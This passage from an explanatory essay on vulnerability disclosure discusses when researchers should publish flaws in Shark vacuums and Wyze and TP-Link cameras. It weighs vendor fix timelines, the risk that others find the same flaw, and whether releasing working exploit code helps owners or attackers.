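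Pressure on vendors is most useful when they can fix the flaw on their own servers. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) notes that the Shark fix should not have required owners to update anything. tokay0 had also found an older Shark vacuum with stricter permissions, so the company apparently had a safer configuration to copy. Both points make the four-month delay hard to justify. Publication left hundreds of thousands of vacuums at risk for a week, but tokay0 withheld the attack code, and there is no public evidence that anyone attacked a customer.

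Flaws in firmware are harder to handle, because each device stays vulnerable until its owner installs the update. One Wyze customer thanked the company for not listing its fixes until people had time to update. That delay is worthwhile, but it can't protect owners indefinitely, because attackers can compare the old firmware with the new and work out what changed.

Someone else may find the same flaw. A contest entrant had already reported the Wi-Fi-name flaw in the Wyze V3 when HiddenLayer's researchers found it in the V3 Pro. evilsocket, who had little experience with the camera's type of processor, began the TP-Link work as a weekend project and used AI tools to explain the code. So a vendor shouldn't assume that a flaw will stay secret for years.

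The researcher can also decide how much to publish. OPSWAT described what its two fixed flaws did but left out the details needed to reproduce them, while evilsocket and the UniPwn researchers released working attacks. Working code lets other researchers check a claim, and it may convince a vendor that denies the problem. But if the flaw is in a camera that many owners will never update, working code probably helps attackers more. Owners usually need only a description of the danger and a workaround. Because tokay0 disclosed the Shark flaw before it was fixed, for example, CyberInsider could advise owners to consider disconnecting their vacuums from the internet when they didn't need the remote features.
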